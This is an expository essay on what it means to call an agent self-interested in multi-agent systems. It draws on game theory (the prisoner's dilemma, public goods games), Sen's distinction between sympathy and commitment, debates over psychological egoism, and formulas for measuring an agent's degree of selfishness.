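# Self-interest in multi-agent systems: what it means, and whether selfish agents can sustain a cooperative society

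## What does it mean to call an agent self-interested?

A multi-agent system is a set of agents that share an environment, where one agent's actions can affect the others. An agent is anything that chooses between actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a firm, an animal, a robot or a trading program. Computer scientists took much of their theory of these systems from economics, along with the habit of calling the agents "self-interested" or "selfish". Neither word has a settled meaning. Some people use "selfish" for an agent that cares about nobody else, while others use it for any agent that acts on its own preferences, which may include a strong preference that other agents do well.

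The difference matters because many people find it obvious that a society of selfish agents must collapse. Whether they are right depends on which usage they mean and what they count as a collapse.

### Payoff, utility and equilibrium

A payoff is what an agent itself receives from an outcome, such as points in a game, food, money, or the reward signal of a learning program. A utility is a number that represents how much the agent prefers that outcome, everything considered. The two can differ. A parent who gives the last slice of cake to a child gets a lower payoff in cake but presumably a higher utility than by keeping it.

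Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009), in the standard textbook *Multiagent Systems*, define a utility function as a mapping from states of the world to real numbers. An agent that does not know which state it will get goes by the expected value. They justify this with a theorem that von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in 1944, which assumes that an agent's preferences over outcomes, and over lotteries between outcomes, obey six axioms. Completeness requires that the agent can compare any two outcomes. Transitivity rules out circular preferences, which would lead an agent to pay to swap item C for B, B for A, and A for C, ending up with the item it started with and less money. The other four concern lotteries (for example, between two lotteries over the same pair of prizes, the agent must prefer the one with the better chance of the better prize). If all six hold, there is a utility function whose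 expected value ranks every lottery just as the agent does. The axioms require the agent's preferences to be consistent but do not limit what it may like.

Multiplying a utility function by a positive constant, or adding a constant to it, gives an equally good description of the same agent, so we cannot simply add one agent's utility to another's. Shoham and Leyton-Brown compare the problem to payments in several currencies with unknown exchange rates. Payoffs measured in the same points can be added, so below we use "does better" to describe a group's payoffs.

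An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. An equilibrium is stable in this limited sense, but it may not be good for any of the agents.

### Two small games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players, Row and Column, each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is Row's payoff and the second is Column's.

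| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose each player wants only the highest payoff for itself. If Column cooperates, Row gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is better for Row either way, so it is a dominant strategy, and the same is true for Column. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, although it gives each player 1 point and both would prefer the 3 they would get from mutual cooperation.

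In Shoham and Leyton-Brown's definition of a prisoner's dilemma, only the order of the payoffs matters. The payoff must be highest for defecting against a cooperator, followed in order by mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and cooperating against a defector. Some authors also require that mutual cooperation give the highest total, as it does here, with 6 points against 5 when one player defects and 2 when both do. The textbook's example has two internet users, who can each run either correct software that slows down when the network is congested or faulty software that does not. If both run the correct version, each has a delay of 1 millisecond, and if both run the faulty version, each has a delay of 3. If only one runs the faulty version, that user has no delay and the other has a delay of 4.

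The linear public goods game extends the problem to a group. Each of n players holds 1 unit and chooses how much of it, $c_i$, to put into a common pool. A multiplier k enlarges the pool, and all n players share the product equally, whether or not they contributed. Player i's payoff is

$$1 - c_i + \frac{k}{n}\,(c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n).$$

A player who contributes one unit gets back k/n, while the group receives k. With four players and a multiplier of 2, everyone ends with 2 units if all contribute and with 1 if nobody does. If one player free-rides while the other three contribute, the free-rider ends with 2.5 units and the contributors with 1.5 each.

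Private and common interests conflict in this game only when k lies between 1 and n. *Awareness in collective decision-making* (2026) explains that contributing doesn't benefit society when k is below 1, and always benefits the contributor when k is above n. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) adds that when k is exactly 1, contributions leave the group total unchanged and nobody has a reason to make them. When k is between 1 and n, a player who wants only its own payoff contributes nothing, and the only equilibrium is for nobody to contribute.

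Both games are social dilemmas because each agent gains by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate. For more complex settings, where no formula gives the payoffs, *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) looks for the same pattern in the data. Individuals who cooperate more than the rest of their group should earn less, and groups that cooperate more should earn more. The four-player example fits this pattern, since the free-rider earns one unit more than each of the others and the group's total falls from 8 to 7.

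### Benevolent agents

Both games assume players who want only their own payoff. Distributed AI, the branch of artificial intelligence that took up groups of interacting programs around 1980, began from nearly the opposite assumption. Its typical problem was dividing one large task among several machines. Under the Contract Net, an early protocol, a program with a task it could not do alone announced it, collected bids from other programs and awarded it to the most suitable bidder. Durfee (1992), in *What Your Computer Really Needs to Know, You Learned in Kindergarten*, a survey of the field, remarks that such schemes generally treat any capable and idle agent as happy to take the work, without considering what the agent gains from it.

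Genesereth, Ginsberg and Rosenschein wrote in 1984 that researchers in distributed AI assumed that agents help one another, while game theorists assumed that they are selfish. A year later, in *Deals Among Rational Agents*, Rosenschein and Genesereth (1985) called the first of these the benevolent agent assumption. (Rosenschein claims credit for the term in a history of the work on his Hebrew University page.) The two complained that virtually everyone in the field gave agents identical or non-conflicting goals, so the field's work had nothing to offer when agents' interests conflicted. They were interested in cases between full agreement and full conflict. Autonomous vehicles from two allied armies may have different errands but still some reason to help each other, and even enemy vehicles may both prefer to put off a fight. An automated secretary has to schedule a meeting with another secretary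 while defending its owner's preferences. Rosenschein and Genesereth proposed a system of binding deals for such agents.

Their account of benevolence combined two ideas. Benevolent agents have goals that do not conflict, and they carry out whatever tasks other agents request. Mohamed and Huhns, in *Multiagent Benevolence as a Societal Norm*, found that later writers tended to keep only one of these ideas. They place Rosenschein and Genesereth with those who define benevolence by common goals. Jennings, Wooldridge, Luck, d'Inverno and several others define it as accepting every request for help.

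The two definitions lead to different behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma. If two agents share the goal of the highest total payoff, each cooperates whatever the other does, because cooperating raises the total from 5 to 6 against a cooperator and from 2 to 5 against a defector. An agent that accepts every request also cooperates if asked, but a selfish partner can ask it to cooperate and then defect, getting 5 points and leaving it with 0. Anyone who makes requests can exploit such an agent, which is a good reason to distinguish this kind of obedience from a shared goal.

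According to Mohamed and Huhns, Durfee and two colleagues also objected in 1987 that Rosenschein and Genesereth had chosen the wrong word. They thought that agents with a common goal are really selfish, since each acts only to further its own interpretation of that goal. An example in Durfee's later survey gives this counterintuitive claim some support. Specialists in marketing, design and manufacture all want to produce a good and profitable car, but they still have to bargain because they have different knowledge and preferences about what such a car would be.

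Durfee also records a dispute over whether it is legitimate to assume common goals. Some researchers called such goals contrived and held that autonomous agents must arrive at cooperation from selfish beginnings. Others replied that the agents are artificial, so their builders can give them common goals if they like. This reply seems right for a warehouse in which one owner programs every robot, but it is much weaker for an open network. Rasmusson and Janson (1999), in *Agents, self-interest and electronic markets*, expect that people who are free to build their own agents will make them self-interested, and that people will choose an agent that serves them over one that serves somebody else at their expense.

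If agents have the same utility for every outcome, they are playing what Shoham and Leyton-Brown call a common-payoff game, and their only problem is coordination. Zero-sum games are the opposite extreme, since one player's gain is the other's loss. Most real situations fall between the two. *Multiagent Framework*, a textbook section, gives the example of two neighbouring shops that both want a clean street but compete for the same customers. The prisoner's dilemma also falls between the extremes, since both players can gain or lose together.

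### The textbook definition and the narrow one

In their chapter on games, Shoham and Leyton-Brown call an agent self-interested if it has its own description of the states of the world it likes, "which can include good things happening to other agents", and acts to bring those states about. Such an agent need not wish anyone harm or care only about itself. Formal self-interest means acting on one's own utility function, whatever that function contains.

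Narrow self-interest is a much stronger condition. It requires an agent's utility to depend only on its own payoff. The parent with the cake does not meet it, because the child's share matters to the parent in itself. Preferences like the parent's are called other-regarding.

An agent can be narrowly self-interested and still care a great deal about what others do. In the textbook's first worked example, Alice can go to a club, go to a film or stay at home. Alone, she would get a utility of 100 from the club and 50 from either of the others. Bob, whom she cannot stand, lowers her utility by 90 if he is at the club and by 40 if he is at the film. If Carol, a friend, is there, she multiplies what is left by 1.5. Given how often Bob and Carol turn up at each place, Alice's expected utility is 51.75 for the club, 50 for home and 46.75 for the film, so she goes to the club. Bob and Carol affect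 the figures for the club and the film, but only through their effect on Alice's evening. Carol's own enjoyment is not counted, so if a pleasant evening is Alice's payoff, she is narrowly self-interested.

Game theorists' vocabulary makes it easy to slip from the formal sense of self-interest to the narrow one. Shoham and Leyton-Brown, like many others, use "utility" and "payoff" interchangeably for the numbers in a game's table. If the 5, 3, 1 and 0 of the prisoner's dilemma are utilities, they already include whatever concern the players have for each other, and defection is the best choice for any formally self-interested player, however kind. If they are payoffs in the strict sense, the argument for defection also requires the premise that the players are narrowly self-interested. A kinder player would assign different utilities to the same payoffs, which would make it a different game.

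d'Inverno and Luck, in *Understanding Autonomous Interaction* (1996), make the slide in the course of an argument about autonomy. They hold that an agent is autonomous only if it generates its own goals, that it will adopt a goal only if doing so is to its advantage, and that "autonomous agents are thus selfish agents". Even a goal that people would call altruistic, they write, always serves a selfish motivation. Their formal model is more modest than this. An autonomous agent, in the model, has a set of things it can do, a set of goals and a set of motivations, and it picks from its store of known goals those that contribute most to its motivations. Nothing in the model restricts the motivations. A wish that some other agent should flourish would qualify. So "selfish" here can mean no more than formally self-interested, and the claim that cooperation happens only when each party sees an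 advantage in it loses most of its bite. If advantage is relative to an agent's motivations, as they say it is, the claim is true of saints.

Mohamed and Huhns object that benevolent agents can be perfectly autonomous. Their example is a driver who stops to drag a mattress off the road, although nobody has asked the driver to do this and nobody will punish a driver who goes round it. In their simulation, removing the mattress takes 10 clock cycles and avoiding it takes 5, and a benevolent car stops only while it still has time to reach the end of the road before its deadline. The example is a fair answer to anyone who equates benevolence with obedience, but not to someone who calls every voluntary act selfish. That second position allows no counterexample, so it can't be used to predict what an agent will do. Mohamed and Huhns make their own case somewhat less clear when they add that benevolence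 benefits the agent in the long run, since an agent that stopped for the sake of that benefit would be narrowly self-interested.

### An agent that wants only another's good

Rasmusson and Janson say that a software travel agent should look after its client, not the airlines' profits, and they call it self-interested for that reason. The "self" here is the client rather than the agent, which shows how broad the formal sense of the term can be.

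The extreme case is a prisoner's dilemma in which Row's utility is Column's payoff and nothing else. Row's cooperation raises Column's payoff from 0 to 3 if Column cooperates and from 1 to 5 if Column defects, so cooperation is Row's dominant strategy. If Column likewise cares only about Row's payoff, mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium, with 3 points each. By the textbook definition, these agents are as self-interested as any pair of defectors, because each has its own description of the states it likes and acts single-mindedly to bring them about. A spiteful agent, whose utility rises as the other's payoff falls, also meets the definition, and it always defects.

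Agents that are self-interested in the formal sense can also reach a bad outcome when they are kind. Suppose that four players of the public goods game each care only about what the other three receive, and that the multiplier is 0.5, so half of every contribution is lost. Each unit contributed still brings the other three players a total of 0.375, and the contributor does not care about its own loss. All four therefore contribute, and each ends with half a unit instead of the one it started with.

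The formal definition of self-interest excludes agents with inconsistent preferences, such as circular ones, and agents that rank outcomes one way but act on somebody else's ranking. Even the second exclusion rules out little. A theorist can describe an agent that grants every request as self-interested by assigning a utility of 1 to any outcome in which it does as it was told, and 0 to the rest. The definition is deliberately broad so that one body of theory can cover egoists, altruists and everyone in between. As a result, nobody can deduce from the definition alone that a society of self-interested agents will collapse. Any prediction also requires specifying the agents' utility functions and the game they are playing.

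### What "collapse" can mean

"Collapse" can mean a breakdown of cooperation, the exhaustion of a shared resource, or the extinction of the population.

Of these, only a breakdown of cooperation can happen in the two games above. Two defectors in the prisoner's dilemma still get a point each, and four players who keep all their units in the public goods game end with exactly what they brought, so the players only miss a gain they could have had. *Awareness in collective decision-making* measures payoffs relative to the outcome where nobody contributes, so universal defection is worth 0 to each player and universal cooperation is worth k − 1. We can also learn little about a society from one round of either game. A cooperative society is a population in which cooperation persists over many interactions, and agents that expect to meet again may have reasons to cooperate that agents in a single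 round lack.

Exhaustion requires a stock that the agents draw down and that recovers only at a limited rate, such as a fishery, and neither game has one. Exhaustion can occur without breakdown, because fishers who all keep to an agreed quota will still exhaust the fishery if they set the quota too high.

Agents can go extinct only if they can die and their survival depends on their payoffs. Suppose that the players of a repeated prisoner's dilemma each need 2 points a round to stay alive. In a population of defectors, each player earns 1 point and the population dies out, while in a population of cooperators, each earns 3 and survives. If the players need only 1 point, the defectors also survive indefinitely. If they need 4, the cooperators die too, and an agent can survive a round only by defecting against a cooperator, which is possible only until the cooperators run out.

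## Can an agent that cares about others still count as selfish?

A parent who goes hungry so that a child can eat is self-interested in the formal sense, because the parent acts on their own preferences, but few people would call that parent selfish. In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth wrote that the first principle of economics is that every agent acts only from self-interest. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen challenged this principle in *Rational Fools* (1977). He doubted that people pursue their own interest in every act, and he did not much care how people defined "rational".

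One can protect Edgeworth's principle by making it true by definition. Economists who use the revealed preference approach infer people's preferences from their choices, so they conclude that someone who buys tea when she could have had coffee prefers tea. If we add that getting what one prefers is always in one's interest, then everyone who chooses consistently is pursuing self-interest, whether they spend on yachts or on famine relief. Sen called this definitional egoism.

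Choices are also a poor guide to preferences. In *Commitment as Motivation*, a study of Sen's theory of agency, Cudd retells Sen's example of people who take turns picking fruit from a basket of apples and mangoes. When one mango is left, a woman who likes mangoes better takes it if she is the last to pick, but takes an apple if somebody else is still to come, because she does not want to be greedy. An observer who saw only her choices would conclude that she prefers mangoes to apples and apples to mangoes. We have to know her reasons to make sense of her behaviour.

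### Sympathy and commitment

Sen distinguished two reasons for taking account of other people, sympathy and commitment. In sympathy, concern for others directly affects your own welfare, as when knowing that a government tortures prisoners makes you ill. In commitment, the knowledge does not make you feel worse, but you think torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it.

He illustrated the difference with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. Boy A tells boy B to choose, and B takes the large apple. When A complains that this was unfair, B asks which one A would have taken. A says the small one, and B replies that A has nothing to complain about, since that is the one he got. If A would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, because B's enjoyment would have pleased him, then B is right and A has lost nothing. A's anger suggests that he would have taken it out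 of commitment to a rule of politeness, even though he would have been worse off. Mark Peacock, in the *Introduction* to a book on Sen, finds that the example leaves much unclear, partly because A could be fond of B and still resent his bad manners.

Sen called behaviour based on sympathy "in an important sense egoistic". A sympathetic person is pleased by others' pleasure and pained by their pain, so by helping them she can also serve herself. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, points out that only actions can be egoistic in this sense, while sympathy may be just a feeling. If you are glad that your neighbour has recovered from an illness, you feel sympathy in Sen's sense, but you have not done anything, so there is no motive to assess. On Peacock's reading, an action is based on sympathy only if it benefits both the other person and the agent, and the agent would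 not have done it without expecting that benefit. So someone can feel sympathy, help, and enjoy having helped without acting *from* sympathy, if she would have helped even without expecting any comfort from it.

Sen first defined commitment as choosing an act that the agent believes will bring them less welfare than another available act. This definition leaves out people who do their duty and happen to gain by it, such as a witness who clears her own name by telling the truth but would have told it anyway. He therefore widened the definition to include choices that maximise the agent's welfare, as long as the agent does not make them for that reason.

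Peacock shows that sympathy and commitment can still overlap. Suppose a woman visits a sick friend because the visit will cheer her up, although she knows that an evening at the cinema would cheer her up more. The visit is a case of sympathy because she acts for the sake of her own welfare, but it is also a commitment by Sen's first definition because she passed over an option that would have given her more welfare. Peacock therefore defines commitment entirely by the agent's reason. A committed person has a reason that would lead her to act however she expected the act to affect her own welfare, and the woman has no such reason.

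Sen's examples of commitment include voting, telling the truth, working hard when nobody is checking, and contributing to public goods. In the four-player public goods game with a multiplier of 2, a player who contributes out of commitment knowingly loses half of each unit she contributes. But Cudd notes that people can also be committed to a class, a community or an economic pressure group, whose cause may be bad. A firm that honours a price-fixing agreement when it could profit by breaking it may be acting from commitment, at its customers' expense.

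### Self-interest in three parts

In the 1980s Sen divided the assumption of self-interest into three assumptions: self-centred welfare, self-welfare goal and self-goal choice. An agent can satisfy any two without satisfying the third.

An agent has self-centred welfare if its welfare depends only on its own consumption. A mother whose happiness rises and falls with her son's does not have self-centred welfare. She may still be self-interested in the other two respects, if her only goal is to be as happy as possible and she looks after her son exactly as far as that goal requires.

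An agent has a self-welfare goal if its only goal is to maximise its own welfare. A man who gives a tenth of his income to a distant hospital because he wants strangers to recover does not meet this condition. He never hears from them, and giving makes him poorer without making him any happier. His welfare depends only on his own consumption, and he is pursuing a goal of his own, but that goal is the strangers' recovery.

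Self-goal choice means that the agent makes every choice to further its own goals, whatever they are. An agent that lacks only this is harder to imagine. Suppose that Row's welfare in the prisoner's dilemma consists of its own points, and that Row's only goal is to get as many as possible. Row still cooperates, even though it knows it would get more by defecting, because it follows the rule of doing whatever would be best if both players did it.

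If all three assumptions hold and the players consume only their own points, both defect in a single round. Cooperation can survive if any one of the assumptions fails. Row may cooperate because the thought of leaving Column with nothing would spoil its pleasure in the extra points, because it wants the highest total, or because it follows the rule. But the failure of an assumption does not guarantee cooperation. A malicious player's welfare is not self-centred either, because it enjoys Column's losses, and a player may follow a rule of revenge.

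Sen's division helps explain why people misunderstand one another about selfish agents. Formal self-interest is roughly self-goal choice alone. Narrow self-interest adds the other two assumptions, at least if the agent's payoff is what it consumes. Sympathy is incompatible only with self-centred welfare, so an economist can add a sympathetic person's concern for others to her utility function and leave the rest of the model unchanged. Gary Becker and others did this. In *Why Exactly is Commitment Important for Rationality?*, Sen (2005) praises their work for broadening the content of self-interest but objects that they still treat rational people as pursuing only self-interest.

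Some behaviour that looks like commitment fits all three assumptions. Cudd's example is a person who keeps promises to build a reputation that will let her consume more later. Throwing away a full packet of cigarettes to avoid smoking them is similar. Other people adopt a principle as part of their identity and are better off, in their own view, for living up to it, so they violate only self-centred welfare. Someone who takes up a moral cause as a goal, regardless of what it does for her, also violates self-welfare goal. Economists can represent all of these people as maximising something. The controversy is over people who let a group's goal replace their own, or who follow a convention without pursuing a goal, because they seem to violate self-goal choice.

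### Can anyone act on goals that are not their own?

Philip Pettit distinguished commitments that modify an agent's goals from commitments that displace them. The first kind made sense to him, since learning what other people want often changes what we want. But he found it hard to understand how an agent could act on a goal that was not its own, because philosophers usually define an agent as something that acts to achieve its goals. Suppose Row cooperates because of a rule. If following the rule is one of Row's goals, self-goal choice holds after all. If it is not, it is unclear why we should count the cooperation as something Row did. Cudd raises the same dilemma about how a commitment could express an agent's agency without becoming one of its own goals.

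Sen answers that we can follow rules of behaviour that go beyond pursuing our goals, even if those goals include the good of others. Living in a society gives us reasons to consider what other people are trying to do. For example, a tenant may turn down her music because her neighbour wants an early night before a hunting trip. She hates hunting, does not share his goal, and would rather have the music on. But she does not think her own goals should always decide the matter when other people have goals too. Pettit could reply that she has the goal of being a considerate neighbour, and it is hard to see what would prove him wrong.

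In the 1970s, Sen made a more formal proposal, describing three ways a player could rank the outcomes of the prisoner's dilemma. The ordinary ranking follows the player's own points. Under an assurance ranking, the player likes mutual cooperation best but still prefers to defect against a defector. Under an other-regarding ranking, the player prefers to cooperate whatever the other does. A player can act *as if* it had one of the last two rankings while actually having the ordinary one. In the conclusion to his book, Peacock notes that Sen's later descriptions of departures from self-goal choice closely resemble this earlier account of acting on an as-if ranking.

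If both players act on other-regarding rankings, both cooperate. If both act on assurance rankings, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, so each player needs some confidence that the other will cooperate. Either way, two cooperators do better by their true rankings than two defectors. Sen also suggested that people have a meta-ranking, which is a ranking of rankings. A player can then judge the other-regarding ranking best while actually having the ordinary one, much as a smoker can wish she did not like cigarettes.

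Cudd concludes that it is rational for a player to act on preferences it does not have, because doing so gives it a better outcome by its actual preferences. As stated, the argument shows only that the two players do better if both do this. If Column acts on an other-regarding ranking, Row can still gain by defecting, so the players face the original dilemma again when they choose which ranking to act on.

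Some defenders of Sen think that the missing goal belongs to the group. When two people carry a piano upstairs, they share the goal of getting it there, and it may not be possible to divide that goal into one for each person. Sen once wrote that "we" may be the natural unit of decision. This seems a reasonable description of two players who ask "what should we do?" and settle on cooperation. It does not fit a player who follows the rule even when facing a known defector, because those two players do not form a "we".

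Cudd's own reply to Pettit is that people have tacit commitments to norms they have absorbed, which regulate what they do without their noticing. A man may cook with mangoes to impress his girlfriend, which is pursuing a goal, or because people cook that way where he comes from and he has never thought of doing otherwise. Cudd counts both as agency because she thinks an agent is something that responds to norms, and forming goals is only one way of responding. Her proposal is plausible for habits, but it helps less with Sen's favourite case, in which a player sees from the payoff table exactly what they will lose by cooperating and cooperates anyway.

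The philosopher Daniel Hausman agreed with Sen that commitment is an important part of human behaviour, but objected to Sen's description of committed people as choosing against their preferences. Hausman wanted economists to reserve the word "preference" for a person's ranking of the options all things considered, including sympathy, duty and taste. In this usage, a person cannot choose against her preferences. Someone who acts from commitment prefers that act, and we can then study why she prefers it.

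Sen resists a single ranking because economists use it for too many purposes. They infer from it what a person will choose, what motivates her and what is good for her. He wrote that a "purely economic man" with one ordering for all these purposes, the rational fool of his title, would be "close to being a social moron". Sen and Hausman disagree less than they appear to. Hausman's all-things-considered ranking is what a game theorist needs to predict a choice, and it is the same as utility in the broad sense. Sen is right that such a ranking doesn't show how well off anyone is, since a player who prefers, all things considered, to keep to a rule and get 0 points satisfies its preferences even though it scores nothing.

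### Psychological egoism

Psychological egoists hold that people always act, in the end, for their own benefit. They claim this as a fact about people and need not approve of it. One popular argument for their view is that whenever we act voluntarily, we do what we most want to do, and doing what we want satisfies our own desire. If so, everything we do is for our own satisfaction, and the man who supports the distant hospital is as selfish as anyone else.

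The usual reply is that the argument confuses who has a desire with what the desire is for. Someone who sees a car crash and phones for an ambulance acts on their own desire, because nobody else's desire could move them to act, but the desire is for the victim to survive. If the ambulance arrives in time, that desire is satisfied even if the caller never learns of it. The philosopher Derek Parfit made a similar point about the word "want", which can mean finding something appealing or merely being moved to bring it about. If I give up my life to save several strangers, I do what I want in the second sense, but that does not mean I was seeking something for myself.

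Joel Feinberg showed the emptiness of the argument in 1958 by asking what would satisfy people who desire only satisfaction. Satisfaction comes from getting what they desire, so the answer is satisfaction again, which is circular. People must want something other than satisfaction, such as food, fame or a child's recovery, to have anything to be satisfied about.

A psychological hedonist has a better argument, because she says what the ultimate goal is. She holds that we ultimately want only pleasure and the absence of pain, and that we help others as a means to these. The ninth-century writer al-Barmaki defended a similar view. He said that people do good for a reward from God, or for profit or praise from other people, and that even the tender-hearted are only soothing their own feelings. This treats every kind act as what Sen calls action based on sympathy. David Hume's counterexample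 was a mother who ruins her health nursing her sick child, then dies of grief when the child's death frees her from that work. A hedonist can answer that the mother could not have borne the guilt of doing less.

Any sacrifice can be explained as an attempt to feel better, so examples of sacrifice alone will not settle the question. A more informative test would be to offer a mother nursing her sick child a pill that makes her believe, falsely and permanently, that the child is well. If she wanted only to feel better, she should take it gladly, since it is much less trouble than nursing. I suspect most parents would be horrified by the offer.

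Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson argued in 1998 that evolution makes the hedonist view unlikely. A parent that wants only pleasure will look after its young only while it believes that doing so will bring pleasure or prevent pain, and it may not always believe this. Natural selection should therefore favour a parent that wants its young to do well for the young's own sake, because its care doesn't depend on such a belief and so is more reliable. The argument is probabilistic, and a hedonist may reply that a baby's crying is painful enough to maintain the belief. Still, the hedonist has to explain why evolution would have produced the less direct mechanism.

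### Adopting another agent's goal

Builders of artificial agents face a similar problem, since they have to decide what an agent's goals will be. In *Rationality in Multi-Agent Systems* (Binmore, Castelfranchi and colleagues, 1998), a published panel discussion, the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi complained that economists tacitly build selfishness into the theory of rational choice. He said the theory, properly understood, is "an empty shell", a method for finding the best move given some set of motives, and that it doesn't specify what those motives should be. An agent can be equally rational whether it is interested in money, art, approval or the good of its group. Altruism might make it less efficient or less competitive, but that wouldn't make it less rational.

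He also warned against treating utility as a motive. Utility is a device for choosing between the things an agent wants, and maximising it does not mean the agent wants utility itself. This answers the psychological egoist's short argument. A rescue robot whose utility function counts survivors is trying to find survivors, and nothing in its program refers to its own satisfaction.

Castelfranchi and Rosaria Conte, his co-author on *Cognitive and Social Action* (1995), call it goal adoption when one agent takes on a goal because another agent has it. Unlike an agent that happens to want the same thing, the adopter would drop the goal if the other agent did. d'Inverno and Luck held that an autonomous agent adopts a goal only when this is to its advantage, but agents can adopt the same goal for different reasons.

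Suppose a climber needs help getting over a difficult ledge. A hired guide may help only to earn a fee, and will stop if the client cannot pay. A partner on the same rope may help because the two have set out to reach the summit together and neither can do it alone. This partner will help without a fee, but might lose interest if the pair gave up the climb. A passing stranger may help for the climber's own sake, and would stop only if the climber no longer wanted or needed help. All three do the same thing at the ledge, so we can tell their motives apart only by changing the circumstances.

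The guide's motive may be entirely narrow, but the stranger's is not. Whether the partner is selfish depends on why the partner wants the joint climb to succeed. A partner who cares only about standing on the summit is using the other climber, even though both benefit. A partner who also wants the other climber to get there has a goal that includes the other person. Someone can also help for reasons beyond their own welfare without helping for the other's sake. Peacock mentions the person who helps others in order to keep God's commandments. Even if she expects no reward, her help is a means to something else.

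Castelfranchi saw two ways to get autonomous agents to heed a group's interests, each using a different kind of goal adoption. One is to use incentives, such as a pollution tax that gives a selfish firm a reason to adopt the public's goal of clean air as a means to profit. The other is to build in sympathy, altruism or a sense of group identity, so that the agent cares about the group directly. Human societies use both. Ken Binmore, an economist on the same panel, doubted that the second would work for people, because he thought no workable society can rely on its members being saints.

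### The definitions compared

Three cases show how far the definitions disagree. A parent goes hungry to feed a child, wants the child fed for the child's own sake, and is also happier when the child has eaten. A trader who has already been paid delivers the goods only because a reputation for honesty will bring in more business. A passenger on an empty tram with no inspector buys a ticket because that is the rule, although the passenger's only goal is their own welfare and the ticket does nothing for it.

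An evolutionary biologist who defines selfishness by reproductive success might well call the parent selfish, since the child carries the parent's genes. Under other definitions, how selfish the parent is depends on how much weight the parent gives to the child's payoff. The definitions below concern what an agent values, aims at or acts on.

| Definition of selfishness | Parent feeding a child | Trader keeping a bargain | Rule-follower who loses by it |
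|---|---|---|---|
| Formal self-interest: acts on its own utility function | Yes | Yes | No, if the rule overrides the passenger's own ranking; yes, if we count keeping the rule as part of that ranking |
| Narrow self-interest: utility depends on its own payoff alone | No | Yes | Yes in what the passenger wants, no in what the passenger does |
| Far-sighted self-interest: narrow, but counts future payoffs and others' responses | No | Yes; a trader who counted only today's payoff would keep the goods | No, since the passenger expects no later return |
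| Self-centred welfare: welfare depends only on its own consumption | No | Yes | Yes |
| Self-welfare goal: its only goal is its own welfare | No; yes, if the parent fed the child only to feel happier | Yes | Yes |
| Self-goal choice: chooses only to further its own goals | Yes | Yes | No; Pettit would say yes, since keeping the rule must be a goal |
| Psychological egoism: every act is ultimately for the agent's own benefit | Yes, for the pleasure of seeing the child eat | Yes | Yes, to avoid feeling guilty |

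## How can the degree of an agent's selfishness be measured?

The definitions compared so far give yes-or-no answers, but most people are selfish only to some degree. Someone might give up one point so that a friend gets five, but refuse to give up four for the same gain. We need a number to describe that person, and researchers have proposed several. Some measure how much weight an agent puts on other agents' payoffs. Others describe a game rather than an agent, and measure how much weight its players would have to put on each other's payoffs before they cooperated.

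From here on, every agent is self-interested in the formal sense. "Collapse" means a breakdown of cooperation, except in one simulated orchard, where it can also mean that the agents have exhausted the apples. We use our own calculations for the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 and for the public goods game, unless we credit a paper.

### A weight on one's own payoff

The simplest formula uses a single number s between 0 and 1. If an agent receives x and its partner receives y, the agent's utility is

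$$u = s\,x + (1-s)\,y.$$

At s = 1 the agent is narrowly self-interested. At 0.5 it values a point equally no matter which agent gets it, and at 0 it wants only the other agent's good.

If Column cooperates, Row gives up 2 points by cooperating too (it gets 3 instead of 5), and Column gains 3 (3 instead of 0). Row therefore prefers to cooperate if 3(1 − s) is greater than 2s, that is, if s is below 0.6. If Column defects, Row loses only 1 point by cooperating and Column gains 4, so Row prefers to cooperate if s is below 0.8. Cooperation is therefore dominant when s is below 0.6, and defection is dominant when s is above 0.8.

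If s is between these values, for example 0.7, Row defects against a cooperator but cooperates with a defector, because a defector gains more from Row's help and Row gives up less by helping. When two such agents meet, neither mutual cooperation nor mutual defection is an equilibrium. The game has two equilibria in which neither player randomises, and in each, one player defects and the other willingly cooperates.

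### Adding a share of the total

Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, start from the game and not from the agent. They add a fraction α of the total payoff of all players to each player's own payoff:

$$r_i = p_i + \alpha\,(p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_n).$$

The selfishness level of the game is the smallest α at which some outcome with the highest possible total is an equilibrium. (Strictly, it is the greatest lower bound of such values, because in some contrived infinite games no smallest value exists.)

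In our prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates with a cooperator now gets 3 + 6α, and one who defects gets 5 + 5α. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium when α is at least 2, so the selfishness level is 2. A quicker calculation uses the original payoffs, where a defector gains 2 points and lowers the total by 1. Apt and Schäfer call the ratio of these numbers the appeal factor of the deviation. When a game has only one best outcome, as here, its selfishness level is the largest appeal factor of any profitable deviation from that outcome.

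For two players, the new payoff is (1 + α) times a player's own payoff plus α times the other's. Dividing by 1 + 2α makes the weights add up to 1 without changing any preference, so the weight on the player's own payoff is

$$s = \frac{1+\alpha}{1+2\alpha}.$$

With α = 2, this gives 3/5, the same 0.6 as before. s stays above 0.5 however large α becomes, so the scale cannot represent an agent that puts others before itself.

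Apt and Schäfer prove that three other published formulas for altruism are equivalent to theirs after a similar conversion. The three formulas mix an agent's payoff with the group's average payoff, the group's total payoff, and the sum of the others' payoffs. In our prisoner's dilemma, the weight on this second term would have to be 0.8, 0.67 and 0.4 respectively. An agent described as "0.4 altruistic" under one formula may therefore be as altruistic as one described as "0.8 altruistic" under another.

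These numbers also depend on measuring everyone's payoffs in the same units. If we recorded Row's points in units half the size, so that its 5, 3, 1 and 0 became 10, 6, 2 and 0, the highest total would come from Row exploiting Column (10 points against 9 for mutual cooperation). Rescaling both players' payoffs by the same factor makes no difference.

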